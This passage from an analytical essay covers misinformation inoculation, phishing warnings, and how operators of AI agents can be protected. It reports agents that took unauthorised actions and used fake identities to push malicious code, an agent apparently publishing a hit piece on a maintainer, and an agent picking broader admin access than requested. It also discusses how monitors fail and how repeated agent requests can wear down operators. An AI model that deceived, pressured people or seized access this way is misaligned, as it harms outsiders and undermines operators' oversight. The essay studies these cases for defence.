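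A larger reanalysis reached the opposite conclusion. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments involving 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more doubtful overall. *Helping people spot misinformation*, an outside commentary by Stafford, called the meta-analysis a direct rebuttal. Two of the meta-analysis's authors had also worked on the YouTube study, so researchers with a stake in the answer produced both reanalyses.

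Higham had warned that the usual measure of success, the difference between average ratings of true and false news, can rise even when discrimination doesn't. This explains some of the earlier disagreement but not the rest, because both sides now use signal detection theory. The choice of headlines also matters. In one study of *Bad News* with 1,002 people in India, discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier.

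Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no reliable change in discrimination or caution. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but could easily have missed a much smaller one. Each test also had only two true headlines, which is very few for measuring how people judge true headlines.

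Practice with feedback may help more than the game alone. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment by Leder and others with 2,558 people, in which some participants played *Bad News* and then did exercises that showed them whether they were right. Their ability to tell true news from false improved by a tiny amount, 0.06 standard deviations. Participants who only played the game did not improve, and their doubt increased about twice as much as the feedback group's.

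The evidence is stronger for the videos than for the games, since the critical reanalysis covered only games, but the training helps only if people use it when nobody is testing them. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) found that inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation in a simulated social-media feed more than labels marking posts as false did. That drop could still come from caution. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results on whether people apply the lessons while scrolling.

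### Talking people out of false beliefs

People who already believe something false need to be open to correction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A course that had taught them to distrust whatever a chatbot told them would have made the false belief harder to correct.

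Most attempts to change such beliefs have little effect. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* combined 56 samples totaling 27,996 people and found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Attempts that checked the facts and addressed a person's specific beliefs could have effects above 0.3. The AI conversations did both, which may be why they worked comparatively well. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports that offering an alternative explanation also helps.

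The same method could spread falsehoods. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants mostly couldn't tell the AI's accurate claims from its false ones. A person who changes her mind whenever a chatbot makes enough factual claims is therefore easy to deceive as well as to correct. She would be safer if she checked some of the claims elsewhere, which takes time but doesn't require her to be stubborn.

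### Warnings and phone calls

A warning gives people new evidence when they need it. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, a third of employees saw a short warning above each simulated phishing message, a third saw a longer one listing reasons for suspicion, and the rest saw none. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for those who saw the short warning and 1,289 for those who saw the long one. Warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, and the extra detail made no reliable difference.

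The warnings in this trial were unusually reliable because the company put them on all the simulated attacks but not on legitimate messages that looked suspicious. If a real filter flagged 80 per cent of phishing messages and 5 per cent of legitimate ones, and one message in a thousand was phishing, only about one warning in 63 would be correct. Employees would soon learn to ignore the warnings, as they ignore the pointless ones that Schneier complained about. They might also trust a phishing message more if it arrived without a warning.

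No trial of this size seems to have tested rules that require a phone call to the supplier. Testing payment fraud on real staff is also awkward. The company in Lain and colleagues' trial tried to send a fake message from its chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused unwanted confusion.

The call is still likely to help much more than training. If approvers make it nine times out of ten, and a call exposes 95 per cent of forged requests, an *s* of 3 per cent falls to 0.44 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent after training like that at UC San Diego Health. The benefit would be smaller if approvers skipped the call mainly when a forgery was convincing, so the company should require a call for every change of account, however genuine the request looks.

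### An assistant that everyone relies on

An AI assistant could make some of these checks before an approver reads the request. The nearest evidence comes from the trial by Lain and colleagues, where software sorted the 7,191 real messages that employees reported. Security staff decided 689 of the cases themselves and overturned the software's verdict 50 times. They had little reason to distrust the software, but their decisions don't measure how often it was wrong about the other nine-tenths of the messages.

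Suppose the company gives every approver the same assistant, which labels requests safe or suspicious. In this invented example, it wrongly labels 5 per cent of forgeries safe, and everyone who receives the same forgery sees the same label. Approvers now check less for themselves, so they accept 30 per cent of the forgeries labelled safe, but only 0.3 per cent of those labelled suspicious. If any of the hundred can approve a payment alone, a thief who sends one forgery to all of them has a 30 per cent chance of success, down from 95 per cent without the assistant.

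It doesn't help if the company already uses 50 fixed pairs, because a wrong label misleads both partners at once. The table shows the thief's chance of getting both partners in any pair to approve. The last column shows his chance when he has found a forgery that the assistant always labels safe.

| Who uses the assistant | Ordinary forgery | Forgery that fools the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.4% | 4.4% |
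| One partner in each pair | 2.2% | 36% |
| Both partners | 5.0% | 99% |

The last column matters because a thief can practise on an assistant as he would on any other software. If the assistant is a commercial product, he can subscribe to it and rewrite his request until it passes.

The company can limit this risk by giving the assistant to only one partner in each pair. That halves the thief's chance with an ordinary forgery compared with no assistant, although a forgery that fools the assistant is still dangerous. Two assistants from different makers might do better, unless they make the same mistakes. The assistant could also compare requests with the company's private records of suppliers, which the thief's copy wouldn't contain, and show approvers what it found instead of a label.

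A shared assistant is easier to correct than a hundred people. If the assistant labels a forged message safe and one employee reports it, the company can block the message for everyone. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, some reports arrived within five minutes. But if employees stop reporting messages that the assistant calls safe, the company may not learn of the mistake until the real supplier asks to be paid.

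## Protecting the people who operate AI systems

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task, such as writing and running code or preparing payments. Unlike an assistant that labels requests, it may need a person's consent before it does anything risky. That person is its operator. If the agent goes about its task in a way that nobody authorised, the operator is often the only person who can refuse.

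Suppose the company with a hundred approvers installs an agent that reads invoices, drafts payments and sends each one to an approver. The company can now lose money even when nobody is trying to steal it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, might do something dangerous. It might make an honest mistake, or follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a file. It might understand the user's goal but take more liberties than the user would allow. Or it might pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not seeing this in practice at the time. An approver who sees only the payment request usually can't tell which of these caused it.

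### A colleague who works with everyone

An agent builds trust through ordinary work. If its payments have been correct for eight months, an approver has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and checking it as carefully as the first would mostly waste her time. Unlike a thief, the agent doesn't have to impersonate someone she trusts, such as the finance director, because she already trusts the agent.

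An agent also gets more practice than a thief. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in permission prompts. At 50 a day, an agent would see 500 of one person's decisions in ten working days, as many as the researchers collected from each person in the experiment with ambiguous digits. A language model doesn't usually change while people are using it, so it won't automatically learn from those decisions. But an agent can keep notes between sessions, and an AI developer can train later models on earlier conversations.

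All hundred approvers would be dealing with copies of the same model, so one misleading explanation could persuade both partners in a pair, just as a wrong label from a shared assistant could mislead them both.

The company has some advantages too. It can test a copy of the agent in a thousand situations before giving it any authority, and erase the copy's memory after each one, while a thief has no copy of an approver to practise on. Once the agent is at work, the company can also keep every message it sends, which it couldn't do with a human colleague who talks to people in the corridor.

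### Two maintainers who refused

In the two best-documented cases of agents pressuring people, the agents pressured outsiders rather than operators. Both involved open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and a person called a maintainer decides which to accept.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public project, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake online identities to press one maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who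 was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the test can't show how often publicly available models would do this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, but the agent also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it from doing so. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent treated the people it contacted as part of a fictional exercise.

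The other case, from February 2026, is less certain because nobody has published a full record of what the agent did. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He turned down a change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, and a post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping soon appeared on the agent's website. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners.

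The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. By their own account, the operator had told the agent to answer comments without asking, hadn't read the post before it appeared, and rarely sent the agent more than ten words at a time. The operator then left it running for six days. Shambaugh gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed it, and 5 per cent that a person was pretending to be an AI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought an agent might do this by itself, but pointed out that a person could easily have prompted it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also urged caution, because people had directed much of the apparently impressive behaviour on a social network for AI agents.

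About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link to its post without reading his. But the post didn't change his decision. He was applying a rule that covered every contributor, so he could refuse without first winning an argument with the agent or defending his reputation. He explained his reasons in public, asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub, which hosts the project, to preserve the account as a record. The maintainer in the AISI case caught the malicious code even though several people seemed to want it accepted.

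An operator is in a harder position than either maintainer. The maintainers could refuse a stranger's code and carry on with their work. If an approver refuses a payment, a supplier waits for its money, and she has to deal with the agent again a few minutes later. Other maintainers may also have accepted malicious code from an agent and not know it yet. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists responded by warning about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

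### What tests and records can catch

The AISI incident happened during a test, where a defender would want it to happen. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs. At that rate, a single run would probably have shown nothing unusual, but ten independent runs would have had about a 90 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour. The actual runs weren't entirely independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

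Testing is much less likely than daily use to reveal rare behaviour. If an agent does something unacceptable once in 10,000 decisions, a test of 1,000 decisions has only about a 10 per cent chance of showing it. A hundred operators who each handle 50 decisions a day would, between them, see it every other day on average. A short test also can't reproduce the trust that builds up over eight months, and an agent may behave differently if something in the test looks artificial.

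Records let AISI's staff review every run afterwards, using software and expert reading, including runs nobody had suspected. But the unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. According to Mitchell, the runs involved more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen. For the company, a record raises the exposure rate *d* only if a person or a program reads it while the bank can still recall the money.

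### Approving without reading

Nobody seems to have counted how many permission requests operators approve unread. The best figures come from Anthropic, which published them to support replacing most of Claude Code's prompts with auto mode, an automatic check. Users approved 93 per cent of prompts according to its earlier post, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 post. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them. Some of those rejections were no doubt about taste rather than safety, but they show that people push back when they see a whole proposal.

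Anthropic also paid for an experiment that measured carelessness more directly. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

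| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode's check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught fewer, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognise.

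The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At the overall refusal rate of 13.6 per cent, two people judging independently would both approve a dangerous command 75 per cent of the time, rising to about 90 per cent after 50 prompts. Two-person approval therefore adds little protection once people have stopped reading the prompts.

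The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than people doing their real jobs. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and people would probably miss more of the subtle ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Its data on real use suggests that people find the prompts tiresome, since 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with them switched off.

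Auto mode does not lose patience, and its ability to block dangerous commands did not decline during long sessions. Anthropic shows it the user's request and the action the agent is about to take, but not the agent's reasons, because Anthropic worried that the agent could talk it into a bad decision. The company could protect its approvers similarly by showing them the new bank account and the supplier's history before the agent's explanation, or instead of it.

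The automatic check also makes mistakes. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overreached, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic therefore still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. That advice makes sense for an operator with three such changes to review in a day, but the experiment gives little reason to expect her to review them well if they are mixed in with a hundred routine prompts.

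### When the agent holds the authority

A company can also remove the operator from the decision. In March 2026, Meta announced that its AI support assistant would be available to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and able to reset passwords. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported in June that hackers claimed to have taken over well-known Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to link them to a new e-mail address. One was the Obama White House account, which the attackers briefly defaced with pro-Iranian images and messages, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

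Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, says the assistant "functioned as intended". Meta blamed a bug in separate code that should have checked whether the e-mail address belonged to the account before sending a reset link. The attackers could not get into accounts that required a second proof of identity at login.

Meta told the Maine Attorney General (2026) that the breach began on 17 April, that it discovered the breach on 31 May, and that 20,225 people were affected. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that the true number may be lower, because some resets may have come from the accounts' real owners.

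The attackers got what an impostor hopes to get from a help desk without having to deceive an employee. People's only role was to design the system and give the assistant its powers. Willison criticised Meta for letting a chatbot take someone through the whole account-recovery process. If Meta's explanation is right, a check in ordinary software would have been a better repair than making the assistant more suspicious. Software can compare two e-mail addresses every time, however the request is worded, just as a browser compares web addresses before it uses a passkey.

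A human help desk would have failed differently, because its employees vary and some might have refused a strange request or asked a colleague about it. With Meta's assistant, the same flaw worked on thousands of accounts over 44 days. Users who had lost their accounts said they had no way to reach a person about the problem, so Meta may have missed reports that could have exposed the attack earlier. But the centralised system was also easy to stop. Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the problem. It could not have corrected a mistaken habit among thousands of help-desk employees that quickly.

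### Taking access away from people

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has proposed moving some authority from people to AI as a security measure. In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024), he considers how AI companies could protect themselves from disloyal employees and outsiders who impersonate them. A system administrator can normally type any command into the computers she looks after. Under what Shlegeris calls trust displacement, she would lose that ability and would instead tell an AI in English what she needed, and the AI would write and run the commands. A spy might be able to write a harmful command that looked innocent to a reviewer, but Shlegeris hopes it would be harder to get an AI to produce one from a description.

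He also suggests that AI could watch every command an employee types, investigate every alert, and set up permissions so detailed that people would find them too tedious to write. All these measures make hacking an operator less worthwhile.

Shlegeris assumes that the AI isn't trying to undermine the company's security, and leaves the opposite case to be addressed separately. He takes the risk that an employee will trick the AI more seriously. He relies on detection, since a spy who would succeed on his hundredth attempt is no danger if the company catches and dismisses him after his first. But the spy can still study publicly available models at home.

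The essayist Gwern objected that security mechanisms become threats themselves as a company gives them more control. An attacker who took over a powerful AI guard could use it to destroy evidence or frame an innocent employee, and anyone who tried to work around the guard would look like an attacker. Intelligence agencies already target system administrators because their accounts are so useful, and Gwern expected them to target the AI for the same reason. He also thought such a system would be hard to test. A company can find out whether a new model is more capable by trying it, but a security system has to withstand attacks its designers didn't think of. He expected early versions to fail, as early operating systems did.

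Another commenter liked the idea of removing direct access but doubted it would be easy. People dislike changing how they work, especially if it adds steps, so managing access well requires a slow change of culture. He would be more hopeful if asking the AI turned out to be quicker than doing the job by hand.

The Meta case illustrates Gwern's worry, but it isn't a close test of Shlegeris's proposal. The strangers who could approach Meta's assistant had no job to lose, while an employee who tries to trick his company's AI risks being fired. The evidence from Claude Code supports AI monitoring better than it supports trust displacement. A monitor that can only block actions can't reset anyone's password, even if an attacker fools it completely. The company would be no worse off than without the monitor, unless employees had become less careful because they relied on it. An AI that acts as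 administrator could do as much damage as the people it replaced, so it would need limits of its own.

### A request for wider access

Agents sometimes try to get more access than their task requires. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but it chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

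Suppose the company's payment agent tells its operator that suppliers are waiting too long to be paid, and asks for permission to update their bank details itself. She has worked with the agent for eight months, and it is right about the delays. The company would respond differently under each of the four positions on how to protect people.

Making people harder to hack would mean preparing the operator for the request. The company could teach her to ask what the agent can't currently do and whether a smaller permission would be enough. It could also remove routine prompts, so that this request isn't her sixty-first of the day, and occasionally insert a harmless test request to check whether she is still reading the requests. Nobody seems to have run a trial of training people to resist requests from an agent they know well, and the phishing trials give little reason for optimism. The test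 requests would at least let the company measure her success rate *s*.

Another approach is to change the system so that the operator no longer makes the decision. She could pass on the agent's request for a new permission, but only a colleague who doesn't work with the agent could grant it, after checking the payment records instead of the agent's explanation. The permission would expire after a month. Even with it, ordinary software would refuse to pay a new account until an employee had phoned the supplier. These measures would protect the company even if the agent had completely persuaded the operator, but some suppliers would still be waiting for payment.

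Those who think people are hard to compromise reliably would point out that a persuasive request can still fail, and that the company has a record of the attempt. This argument is weaker for an AI agent than for a thief, because a refusal does not normally expose the agent. If the operator refuses 97 of every 100 such requests and nobody keeps count, the agent has a better than even chance of getting her consent within 23 requests. The company can restore the risk of exposure by sending repeated requests to its security team. Claude Code similarly returns decisions to a person after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

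Someone who wants people to stay open to influence would emphasise that the agent may be right. An operator who refuses everything will miss real problems, and her colleagues may respond by switching the checks off. She should therefore be free to listen to the agent and agree with it. It does little harm for her to be easily persuaded if her agreement doesn't release anything by itself, as with a cashier whose safe has a time lock. The company could also create a decoy permission that no task requires, so that any attempt to use it would raise an alarm.

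The positions differ on whether training the operator is worth the money and how much delay the company should accept. But none of them requires letting her grant the access alone, in the middle of a conversation with the agent. All of them are compatible with a limited trial in which the agent updated the details of ten small suppliers for a month while employees continued to telephone each one. If the calls confirmed every change, the company would have evidence for wider access that didn't depend on how well the agent had argued for it. But ten suppliers may not change their details even once in a month, so the trial might have to run much longer to produce any evidence.
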